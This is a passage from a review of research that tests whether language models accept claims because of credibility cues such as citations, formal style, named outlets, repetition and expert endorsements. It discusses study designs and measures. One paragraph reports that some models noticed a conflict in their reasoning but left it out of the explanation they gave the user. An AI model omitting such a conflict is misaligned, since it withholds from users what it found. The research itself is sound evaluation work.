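| Neutral padding | Insulin is made in the pancreas (second item on the list, copied on Tuesday). | The same, with "spleen" |
| Journal citation | Insulin is made in the pancreas (Harlow et al., 2019, Journal of Hormone Studies). | The same, with "spleen" |
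| Forum post | Insulin is made in the pancreas (posted by bluefin72 in a health forum thread). | The same, with "spleen" |

The padding, the citation and the forum label each add eight words to the bare sentence. The difference in acceptance between the cited and padded versions therefore measures the citation's effect as a cue, and the difference between the padded version and the bare sentence shows whether extra words matter on their own. Comparing the cited version only with the bare sentence would combine the effect of the citation with the effect of the added length.

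Adding a label doesn't change the claim's wording. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), for example, keeps the titles and abstracts of 1,250 computer science papers word for word and varies signals of authority. The alternative is to have a model rewrite the whole text in another register. This is closer to the text models are given in real use, but it changes many things at once. Luo and colleagues turned each passage into a three-sentence LinkedIn post, an encyclopaedia-style article and a formal paper. For the stab wound, the post has 120 words and the article has 581. Claude Sonnet 5 was less likely to use the false documents as they became more formal, which looks like the opposite of deference to authority. But the formal documents also contained more false detail that it could detect, so the design can't show whether formality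 itself had any effect.

A source's relevance needs the same care as length. If an item cites a heart surgery journal for a claim about a film, a model may reject the claim because of the mismatch.

Two further controls help explain an effect once a tester has found one. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a test in African languages, includes a condition that names a false answer but tells the model not to rely on it. If models still choose that answer more often, mentioning it is enough to have an effect, even without an endorsement. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) puts a note before each question, such as one saying that respected authorities favour option A. The note points to the right option in some prompts and the wrong one in others. If every note were misleading, a model that follows authority and a model that any note distracts would both make more errors. When the note is correct, the first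 model improves and the second still gets worse.

Finally, the tester checks that the model can answer the question correctly when asked plainly. Luo and colleagues kept a question only if each of their five models answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without any document, and 86 questions passed. Without this check, a tester could mistake ignorance for deference, since relying on a journal over a forum is reasonable when a model can't answer where insulin is made. The check needs enough repetitions, because with five attempts per question, as in one part of their study, a model that is right only half the time has a 19% chance of getting at least four right. The check also selects questions that every model answers reliably, where cues probably have the least influence. Testers can still use the rejected questions if they report those results separately.

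The number of claims matters more than the number of prompts. Putting one claim to a model in four formats, ten times each, gives 40 responses but tests only one fact. For this reason, Luo and colleagues averaged the repeated responses to each multiple-choice question before calculating the margin of error across questions.

### Reading off what the model believes

The most direct measure of belief is P(True). The tester shows the model a claim, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability the model gives to "True" as its next token. One difficulty is that the model can begin its answer in other ways. Suppose it gives 30% to "True", 10% to "False" and the remaining 60% to openings such as "The" or "Yes". P(True) is then only 30%, although the model favours "True" by three to one. A normalised version corrects for this:

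normalised P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

In the example, the correction gives 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%. It matters most when a cue changes how a model begins its answer, because plain P(True) could then fall even if the probability of "True" relative to "False" stays the same.

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compared both versions with a third measure, which turns the question round. It asks how probable the words of the claim are after an introduction announcing a true statement and after one announcing a false statement. Let L₁ and L₀ be the average log probabilities per token in the two cases. If true and false claims are equally common, the confidence is

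1 / (1 + e^(−(L₁ − L₀)))

If L₁ is −2.1 and L₀ is −2.5, for instance, the difference is 0.4 and the confidence is 60%. A rare word in the claim lowers both averages, so much of its effect cancels. The team tested 12 pairs of base and post-trained models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on short factual statements. For English, the averages were:

| Measure | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
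| P(True) | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Comparison of the two introductions | 0.16 | 0.78 |

None of these measures is precise, at least in models of this size. Both normalised P(True) and the comparison separated true from false claims less well after post-training and with a chat template, the fixed layout that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The comparison's calibration error also rose from about 0.1 on balanced sets to 0.4 on the most lopsided ones, unless the team corrected for the share of true claims. In a test of cues, the wording of the citation will affect the result unless the tester counts only the claim's tokens. All three measures require token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

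A tester can ask any chatbot how likely a claim is to be true and record the percentage it gives. Models often answer with a few round figures, so a small cue effect can disappear when nearly every answer is 90% or 95%. Asking for a rating may also make a model respond differently than it would in ordinary use. Luo and colleagues had models rate how plausible the false documents were on a scale from 0 to 3. In some cases a model rated a document 3 but raised an objection when asked to do something with it, so the rating alone would have counted that model as fooled.

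Free-text answers are closer to what users see, but someone has to decide whether each answer accepts the claim. When there are thousands of answers, the judge is usually another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the model it scores. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge the source text raised its recall, the share of real problems it flagged, by 32 percentage points. For a test of cues, the judge needs the correct answer to each claim and more categories than "right" and "wrong", because a response like "I can't find this paper, but insulin is indeed made in the pancreas" rejects the citation but accepts the claim.

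The fourth method is to give the model a task that uses the claim. Luo and colleagues attached each document to a request, such as expanding personal study notes or updating an emergency department's protocol, and had a judge record whether the model did the task and whether it pointed out the error. Most models usually did the task, but this doesn't prove they believed the claim, because a model can follow an instruction it has reason to question. Pointing out the error is better evidence of what a model believes, but failing to mention it doesn't prove belief either. In the multiple-choice part of the study, where a false passage came before the question, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanation for the user, so some of their answers left out a conflict they had already identified.

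The models were also less likely to point out an error when the false claim was more plausible. The share of responses that did so fell from nearly all to about a quarter as the models' own ratings of a document rose. A test built on crude falsehoods would therefore make models seem much better at catching errors than a test built on subtle ones. To reduce the risk of being misled, a tester can use two of the four methods on the same items, preferably a task together with either P(True) or a rating.

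### AuthorityBench: true and false claims with citations

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, the largest crossed test of citations so far. Built from four existing sets of questions and claims, it has 110,282 claims about law, medicine, science and general knowledge, about half of them true. Each claim appears once with a real citation and once with a fabricated one, which makes 220,564 prompts. Each also appears without a citation as a baseline. The citations give an author, a journal or other venue, and a year, in one of 40 sentence patterns such as "According to [source]".

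The team ran three small models on the full set and four others on a balanced sample of 15,000. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, then marked each response as a hallucination or not. For a true claim, this mostly means that the model denied a correct fact. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points:

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation (%) | Errors on true claims, fabricated citation (%) | Reported rise (points) | Errors on false claims with a fabricated citation |
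|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 22.3 | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6 | 37.3 | 19.6 | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1 | 47.1 | 15.0 | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5 | 22.7 | 10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9 | 40.6 | 3.8 | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0 | 24.1 | 3.7 | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 3.2 | Hardly changed |

(For Llama, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 4B, the reported rise is up to a point smaller than the difference between the columns, probably because its baseline came from the full set.)

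Khurana and colleagues describe the rise as a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure". The last column makes that doubtful for the three models at the top. A model that defers to citations should accept more claims, both true and false, and so make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku instead accepted fewer claims of both kinds when a fabricated citation came with them, which suggests that they treated the citation as suspect.

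The measures d′ and c, for discernment and reluctance to agree, make this clearer. Claude Haiku's error rate on false claims was 17.0% without a citation and about 6.5 points lower with a fabricated one. If every response that the judge didn't mark as an error on a true claim counts as acceptance, the figures are:

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
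| No citation | 67.9% | 17.0% | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated citation | 52.9% | 10.5% | 1.33 | 0.59 |

Claude Haiku became much more reluctant to accept a claim but only slightly worse at telling true from false. Gemma 4 31B made more errors on both true and false claims, so it lost some ability to tell them apart. Averaging over true and false claims would hide this difference, and only a crossed design can reveal it. The same figures contradict the paper's claim that every model does worst on true claims with a fabricated citation. Gemma 3 4B misjudged 42.2% of false claims that had no citation, and DeepSeek misjudged 19.4%. Both models had lower error rates on true claims with a fabricated citation.

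Some of the "errors" on true claims may not be errors. "According to Harlow et al., insulin is made in the pancreas" makes two assertions, one about insulin and one about what Harlow wrote. If Harlow doesn't exist, a model that rejects the sentence is right about the second. A cautious assistant might also reasonably decline to confirm a statement with an invented source, especially if a user could copy it into a report. The model is clearly wrong only if it says that insulin isn't made in the pancreas. Asking about the claim and the source separately would show whether the model rejects the claim or only the source.

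The real citations don't solve the problem, because "real" means only that the publication exists. They also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points in GPT 5.4 mini, and Khurana and colleagues conclude that the presence of a citation is itself harmful. But the team paired half of all citations with claims from another field. They had no real citations for general knowledge, so they borrowed authors, journals and years from the other three fields. A real medical paper cited for a fact about a film is still a false attribution. Fabricated citations also did the most damage in general knowledge, where Llama and Claude Haiku had error rates of 77–78% on true claims.

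Irrelevant citations explain some of the results but not all. For legal claims, DeepSeek was wrong 7.0% of the time with a legal citation and 35.7% with one from another field. But Claude Haiku was no more accurate in any field when the citation came from the same field as the claim. A better test would include true claims with citations to papers that support them. False claims rarely have such papers, so a tester can't fully vary the truth of a claim and the accuracy of its citation independently. Formal wording is easier to vary separately from truth because it adds no assertion that could be false.

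The judge, Qwen3-8B, is another weakness. Although it received the correct answer to each claim, it could give only one yes-or-no verdict and could not look up sources. A response that confirmed a fact but questioned its citation might have gone into either category. If the judge misclassified such responses, the errors would add to the apparent effect of citations, because responses to uncited claims contain no such remarks. Two researchers checked 1,500 responses and agreed on 90.7% of them, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83. These figures appear to measure the researchers' agreement with each other, not with the judge.

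Khurana and colleagues also varied the prestige of the journal and the origin of the author's surname. They sorted 480 venues into four tiers, and error rates with fabricated citations differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers, in no consistent order. For the models they tested on the full set, error rates differed by 0.7 to 1.9 points across surnames from seven regions. They conclude that a fictitious article in Nature has no more influence than one in an obscure journal. However, the reported rates seem to combine true and false claims. If so, they could hide a prestige effect. If a famous journal raised acceptance of both kinds of claim by 10 points, errors would rise by 10 points on false claims and fall by 10 on true ones, and the combined rate would stay the same. Separate acceptance rates for true and false claims would show whether the null result holds.

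The placement of the citation made a difference of 4 to 17 points, depending on the model. Opening with "According to [source]" was one of the two worst patterns in five models, and giving just a name and a year was the safest in six. A tester who uses a single pattern may measure the effect of the pattern as much as that of the citation, so it is better to use several.

### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

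The 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in The Lancet Digital Health is probably the best-known evidence that models trust medical claims for how they sound. Its headline result, as reported by Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, is that 20 models accepted false medical advice 46.1% of the time in hospital discharge notes and 8.9% of the time in Reddit posts. These figures are for neutral prompts, which simply asked whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. The whole study used more than 3.4 million prompts. (A press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and over a million prompts, perhaps from an earlier version of the work.)

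Omar and colleagues used three sets of material. The first was real discharge notes, each with one false recommendation inserted by physicians, such as drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The second was 140 health myths chosen from more than 760 forum posts, and the third was 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. Science-Based Medicine says the same false claims appeared in the different formats, but the more detailed *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes separate sets of claims, as does Mount Sinai.

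If the forum posts and discharge notes contained different claims, the gap between 46.1% and 8.9% can't be attributed to format. One of the forum myths concerned rectal garlic, and popular myths like this have often attracted public corrections that a model could learn from. Advice to drink cold milk sounds harmless and may have no published correction. A discharge note also surrounds its one false sentence with genuine medical detail, so the model has more text to search. Luo and colleagues point out that the study didn't check whether each model knew the relevant facts.

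Physicians also wrote the clinical scenarios, yet models accepted few of the false claims in them under neutral prompts. This suggests that something besides professional medical language contributed to the 46.1%, though the comparison is loose because the scenarios were shorter than the hospital notes and made different claims.

A second problem would remain even if Omar and colleagues had put every claim into every format. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, a repost of a Lancet commentary, the prompts all contained fabricated medical information. A model that rejected everything from Reddit would have a perfect score on the Reddit posts. Suppose two models both accept 46% of false notes and 9% of false posts, and a tester then adds true notes and true posts:

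| Invented model | True notes accepted | d′ for notes | True posts accepted | d′ for posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning about forums | 95% | 1.75 | 85% | 2.38 |
| Distrustful of forums | 95% | 1.75 | 20% | 0.50 |

The first model is better at judging posts than notes, and the second can barely tell true posts from false ones. The two perform identically on false claims. The study can't show which one the real models resemble, so it doesn't support the reassuring idea that models are most careful with informal health talk.

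Refusals create the same ambiguity. Dennstädt notes that the medical model MediPhi accepted 0% of the false claims because it refused to answer almost everything. Gemma-3-4b-it accepted over 60%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, which was, according to Dennstädt, the best result among models that gave usable answers. But even this result doesn't show how often GPT-4o would have accepted good advice.

A less-noticed part of the study gives better evidence about cues because it kept the claims the same. Omar and colleagues repeated every case with ten kinds of flawed argument added to the prompt, including a senior clinician's endorsement of the recommendation. Science-Based Medicine reports that this endorsement raised acceptance from 32% to 35% across all the material, and that a warning of dire consequences raised it to 34%. The controlled effect of a doctor's endorsement was therefore about 3 points,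 compared with the 37-point difference between notes and posts. Even the 3-point figure is flawed, because in the published examples the neutral prompt asks whether the advice contains anything incorrect, while the clinician prompt asks whether it is correct. A model that tends to answer "yes" would reject the advice in the first case and accept it in the second.

Adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance to about one in eight. This could mean that models detect a weak argument and check the claim more carefully, or that they reject claims at any sign of persuasion. Some models seem to have been generally inclined to find fault, reporting a logical fallacy in up to 62% of neutral prompts. The test did not include sound advice with the same appeals to popularity. The share of such advice accepted would have shown which explanation was right.

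The study is still a useful warning about a specific task. A hospital that uses a model to summarise discharge notes needs to know whether it will catch one bad recommendation in a long, otherwise accurate document, and many of these models often missed it. That conclusion holds regardless of why they missed it. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes a stronger one from Eyal Klang, who co-led the work: "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written." To support this, the team would have to show that a claim's wording affects the models more than its truth does, and they can't measure the effect of truth without testing true claims too.

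### Entertainment news in the style of hard news

In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) tested for the opposite error, in which a model calls a genuine article fake. All the test articles were genuine and came from GossipCop, a collection of articles labelled real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of 1,421 entertainment articles fake, compared with 7.4% of 379 hard-news articles on subjects such as crime and court cases. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% and 12.1% fake, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no clear gap between the two kinds of article.

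The gap might come from the gossipy style or from the subject matter. To test this, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the real entertainment articles as hard news, keeping the main facts. If style were responsible, the models should have called fewer of the rewritten articles fake. DeepSeek called 10% fake both before and after the rewrite, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%.

Besides changing the style, the rewriting cut the average article from 231 words to 139 and, according to an automatic check, removed about half of the named people, places and organisations. A model could use names and details to recognise a real event, so losing them may have cancelled out any benefit from a more sober tone. A shortened version in the original gossipy style would have shown how much the length mattered.

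Fifty articles are also too few to detect a modest effect. After the rewriting, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict from real to fake on seven articles and from fake to real on two. If rewriting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. DeepSeek corrected three of its five errors, but its verdicts were unstable. When Lai reran the 249 real entertainment articles that DeepSeek had called fake, with the same prompt and a temperature of zero, 37.8% of the verdicts changed. At that rate, about two of the five errors would have disappeared without any rewriting. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a large effect of style, and it can't rule out a moderate one. To detect smaller effects, a tester should run every version of every item several times, including the unchanged original.

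The 50 articles were all genuine, so even a rise in trust after rewriting would not have shown better judgment. Lai avoided this problem in another experiment by testing both real and fake articles. Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news reversed 77 of 155 false accusations against real articles, though some of those would probably have changed on another run anyway. DeepSeek caught 53.9% of 347 fake articles with the new prompt and 51.3% with the old one, so it trusted more real articles without detectably missing more fakes.

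## Testing which source a model believes when sources disagree

Most of the tests so far give a model one claim at a time, but a chatbot with web search often has to answer from several pages that contradict one another. To study this, a tester gives the model a question with two or more passages that answer it differently, then records which passage the model's answer follows. Real passages usually differ in several ways, so the tester also has to find out which difference decided the answer.

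### Four reasons for a choice

Suppose a user asks when a town's library opened. One passage gives 1962, another gives 1968, and the model answers 1962. It may have done so because the 1962 passage was more relevant, for instance if it repeated the words of the question while the other described the town centre in general. The 1962 passage may also have been more formal in style, or have had the town archive's name on it while the other came from an anonymous user. Or a third passage may have given 1962 too. To tell these explanations apart, the tester changes only one factor at a time: relevance, style, named source or the number of sources that agree.

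The order of the passages can also affect the answer, so testers present each pair in both orders. A model that always follows the first passage then agrees with each passage half the time, which counts as no preference between them.

### Relevance and style

An early and influential test found that a passage's relevance affected which answer a model gave, while its style had little effect. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on both sides and kept the most relevant passage from each page. For one of their models, Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat, this produced 238 questions and 2,208 passages averaging 365 words. They then paired each passage with passages that gave the opposite answer and told the model to use only the text provided.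 A passage's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave the passage's answer. If a passage is paired with six others, each pair is shown in both orders, and the model gives the passage's answer in 9 of the 12 trials, its win rate is 75%.

Features such as readability and positive tone were poor predictors of the win rate. Edits to the passages were also compared with a meaningless edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the text more confident had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

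That sentence contains no evidence, so the gain it produced is clearly a fault. Whether the models were wrong to ignore style is less clear. Wan and colleagues argue that training should bring models closer to human judgment, which gives weight to references and a neutral tone. But people also rated an abstract higher when it included a meaningless equation. The questions also have no settled answers, so a win rate can show what a model follows but not whether following it leads to error.

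Later findings on style and sources mostly concern different cues. Li and colleagues found that models favoured facts from newspapers over facts from novels, but those models had learned the facts in training, whereas Wan and colleagues put the passages in the prompt. Their result for references also fits AuthorityBench, where adding a citation made several models less willing to accept a claim. Most importantly, they left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so their test says little about what happens when a model can see where a passage came from. (The five models they tested, which included GPT-4 and an early Claude, are also long out of date.)

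### The name on the passage

Schuster and colleagues did the reverse, removing differences of style and varying the source. They used 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, so that no model could already know the answers. Each prompt had two tables about the same entity, identical except for one value, such as a person's nationality. The sources were also fictional, so one table might come from a newspaper in an invented town and the other from a social media user with a random name. They tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 7,440 such conflicts, with the tables in both orders.

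A model may lean towards one value before it sees any source, so the team measured the change that the sources made:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 60% without sources and 75% when A comes from a newspaper and B from a social media user, its preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points.

All 13 models favoured a table with any source over one with no source. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of them placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, gender and age had only weak effects. With "Can't be answered" added as an option, seven models gave it a probability below 4%, even when the tables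 had no sources and nothing in the prompt favoured either value. The ranking of sources stayed the same in 11 of the 13 models after this change.

These results don't conflict with those of Wan and colleagues, because a model's answer can depend on the source named above a passage even if it doesn't depend on how the passage sounds.

### Repetition and agreement

The preference for institutions was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three arrangements and measured how far the models' source preference changed from the ordinary one-against-one contest:

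| Support for the social media answer | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| One table with two users named above it | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |

The models favoured the social media answer in both arrangements that repeated the table, but not when a single table appeared under two users' names. They were therefore mostly responding to seeing the same text twice, rather than deferring to a majority. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

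Even a true majority of sources can deserve little weight, since five websites that copy one press release provide only one piece of evidence. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) separated copies from independent observations in 500 invented scenarios, 300 of which form a tightly matched core. In that core, Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 2.0 percentage points when a report appeared twice and by 5.7 points when a second speaker passed on the same record. They shifted by a further 58.7 points when the second speaker had a separate record. This is roughly the right pattern, since only the separate record adds much evidence.

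Repetition had a small effect here, compared with 30 points in the study by Schuster and colleagues. Qwen3.5-27B is newer than their models, and the scenarios describe events in prose instead of tables, but neither study can show which difference matters. Presentation still affected the model, since reversing the order of the reports in the text shifted its choice by 43.7 points, even though the timing of the events stayed the same. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) varies both how one speaker in a group conversation presents an estimate and how many others share it.

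### Experts, friends and other models

A prompt can also report other people's answers without giving their reasons. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) added a line to yes-or-no questions saying, for example, that nine domain experts had all answered no. In other prompts, the same answer came from friends or other language models. Groups had one, three, five or nine members and were right half the time. Four models answered 300 questions from each of three sets: BoolQ (about a passage in the prompt), StrategyQA (which takes several steps of reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgments).

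With only two possible answers, following a wrong group is the same as answering wrongly. The fair comparison is therefore with the models' errors when they had no advice:

| Questions | Wrong with no advice, range across models | Wrong when nine other models were wrong | Wrong when nine experts were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
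| ETHICS | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

On BoolQ, the error rate rose by about 25 percentage points with nine mistaken experts, but only by about 5 with nine mistaken models. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

Deferring to experts isn't necessarily a mistake, although Bajaj and Tiganj call this "harmful conformity". The models had no way of knowing that the groups were right only half the time. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, which is odds of 9 to 1, and an expert who is right 80% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model should divide its odds by 4, which leaves 2.25 to 1, and keep its answer. If a second, equally reliable independent expert also disagrees, the odds fall to 0.56 to 1 and the model should switch. Nine unanimous experts would justify switching even if each were much less reliable. The criticism is strongest for BoolQ, where the model could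 check the experts' answers against the passage.

For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also measured the shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects on the log-odds add up. On BoolQ, nine experts who gave the wrong answer shifted the log-odds towards it by 7.97 on average, nine other models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. A shift of 7.97 multiplies the odds by about 2,900. Divided among nine independent experts, it comes to 0.89 each, the correct shift for an expert who is right 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for other models and 56% for friends. The prompt didn't specify whether the experts had worked independently. Llama's response would be reasonable if they had, but much too strong if they had all consulted the same textbook.

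In a second experiment, one expert and one other model gave opposite answers. The four models changed their original answer on only about 7% of BoolQ and StrategyQA questions and 13% of ETHICS questions. When they did, they moved towards the expert in 91% of cases on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. With a friend in place of the expert, they more often moved towards the other model, so the label affected the direction of a change.

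### Whether the speaker suits the claim

Deference to "domain experts" doesn't settle which source a model will believe when the expert's field doesn't match the claim. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) adapted an experiment in which people from 24 countries rated vague New-Age statements, some attributed to a physicist and some to a spiritual leader. A sample of 301 of these people rated the physicist's statements 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. Guan gave the same statements to six models, both directly and with instructions to answer as one of the 301 people. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the other two were ties.

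He then replaced the New-Age vocabulary with physics terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence". The statements were still meaningless, but the models now rated the scientist higher in ten of the twelve comparisons. Most of the change came from lower ratings for the spiritual leader. The models therefore responded to the match between speaker and wording, and did not simply favour the scientist.

Each kind of wording had only two statements, so another pair might give a different result. The word "credible" is also ambiguous, since a model might give a physicist's New-Age statement a low rating because it doubts that a physicist would say it. Qwen3.5-27B, answering directly, gave the physicist's New-Age statements the lowest possible rating every time. Asking about the statement and the speaker separately would help, as with invented citations.

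A second experiment replaced job titles with track records. In an invented village, one forecaster had correctly predicted the river level in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. Each then endorsed explanations of local events, such as that goat pens or spirits had caused a fever. Five of the six models rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher, out of 100, when the better forecaster endorsed them. For spiritual explanations the difference was at most 6 points, partly because the models already gave spirits almost no credence. But when Guan told them that spirits existed in the village, the forecaster's track record still affected ratings of natural explanations more than spiritual ones in four of the five.

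### Knowing a reputation and using it

Using real news outlets in a test brings in whatever the model has already learned about them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences varied more among news outlets than among academic journals or online shops. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the sources in the same order.

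Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested models that read images. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles, changing only which of eight outlets was named at the top of the page. They asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No." For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the log-odds of "Yes" ranged from +6.32 for the New York Times to −4.59 for the National Enquirer, equivalent to probabilities of 99.8% and 1%. The ranking correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings, but with only eight outlets the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. A logo without a readable name also produced a large range.

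Liao and Cao also wrote well-sourced and poorly sourced versions of the same facts. The outlet's identity had about 1.8 times as much effect as the quality of the sourcing. Across seven models, the brand and the web domain could override the content, but a named author, claims of authority in the text and the page layout did not. Layout still had some effect, since presenting an article as a social media card lowered its credibility by 2.2 log-odds. As in the earlier results, the named source mattered more than style.

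However, the question was about the news source, and the New York Times is a credible newspaper even if one article is poorly sourced. A model that answers "Yes" may know the newspaper's reputation without believing the article. To test belief, Liao and Cao would have had to ask whether the article's claims were true.

When researchers asked about claims instead, the outlet's reliability hardly mattered. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that one of 132 real news outlets had given a certain figure and asked again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, twice or three times the correct value. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the model's revision correlated at 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When two outlets were credited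 with the same figure on the same question, the more reliable one produced the larger revision in only 51–52% of comparisons.

The models could judge the outlets' reliability to some extent. When prompted to rate it first, they gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional ones. Under that prompt, the size of their revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the professional ones. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at using the outlet's reliability.

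These results seem to contradict the strong preferences that Schuster and colleagues found, but the two studies compared different sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news outlets with each other, while Schuster and colleagues compared institutions with anonymous users. The models in the Ashkinaze study could also give their own answer, which models can't do with invented facts. Both studies found some preference for popular sources.

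Zhang and colleagues separated knowing from using more cleanly, because they put the track records in the prompt. Two sources disagreed, and one had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports while the other had been right in 4 of 8. The team asked which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which answer the evidence supported. Then they swapped the records and measured how much the model's choice changed:

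| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

If nothing else favours either answer, a careful reader would follow the source with the better record both times, and the change would be 100 points. Only GPT-6 Sol did this. Asking only the first question would have revealed no notable difference between the models.

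How the facts were presented strongly affected the result. Restating the relevant facts, including the track records, raised the effect of the swap in Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Laying the facts out as a record and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4. A low score under one prompt therefore doesn't show that a model can't use a track record.

### How far a finding should move a belief

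Preference tests show which source a model follows, but rarely how much weight the source deserved. The EDB-Bio benchmark provides a way to judge this for experimental results in biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built 96,000 training cases from published data, plus separate test cases. Each case has a hypothesis that an experiment has already tested, such as that a particular drug reduces a particular gene's activity in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the experiment that tested the hypothesis, and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true.

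The team measured the weight of each result as the change it made in the model's log-odds:

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

The weight a model gives a result is measured in decibans. If a result raises the model's probability for a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1 to 4 and the weight is 6 decibans. One such change can't show whether 6 was right, but the team could collect many changes of about that size. They could then check how much more often the hypotheses were true after these changes than after changes near zero, comparing cases with similar starting probabilities. A slope, β, summarises the comparison. If β is 1, the changes are the right size on average, and if it is below 1, they are too large.

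All the models had a slope below 1, so they overreacted to evidence. Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without written reasoning, had the lowest slope, 0.13. When it raised its probability from 50% to 80%, the evidence justified raising it only to about 54%. A version of the same model that the team had trained on the task had the highest slope, 0.89. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were in between.

The models were much better at changing their probabilities in the right direction than by the right amount. On average, every model raised its probability after a supporting result, lowered it after a contrary one, and changed it little after an inconclusive one. The models had more trouble judging relevance. In the drug experiments, all of them gave too little weight to results from a different drug that works in the same way, and nearly all gave too much to broad summaries of activity across all genes.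 Wan and colleagues measured relevance partly by shared words, and these errors show that this is a poor substitute for an expert's judgment, since a drug with a different name can be the more informative comparison.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.737 and 0.752. But their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low overall. This is compatible with overreacting to each result, because a model can start with too low a probability and then adjust it too much. The low starting point may be partly an effect of the test, since the team made half the hypotheses true, while the original data were unbalanced.

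EDB-Bio doesn't test credibility cues, because all results in a given field have the same plain format. But a tester could use its method to do so by showing the same result with and without the name of a famous institution and measuring the difference in decibans. Igoe and colleagues suggest using the approach to study institutional affiliations and conflicts of interest.

### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

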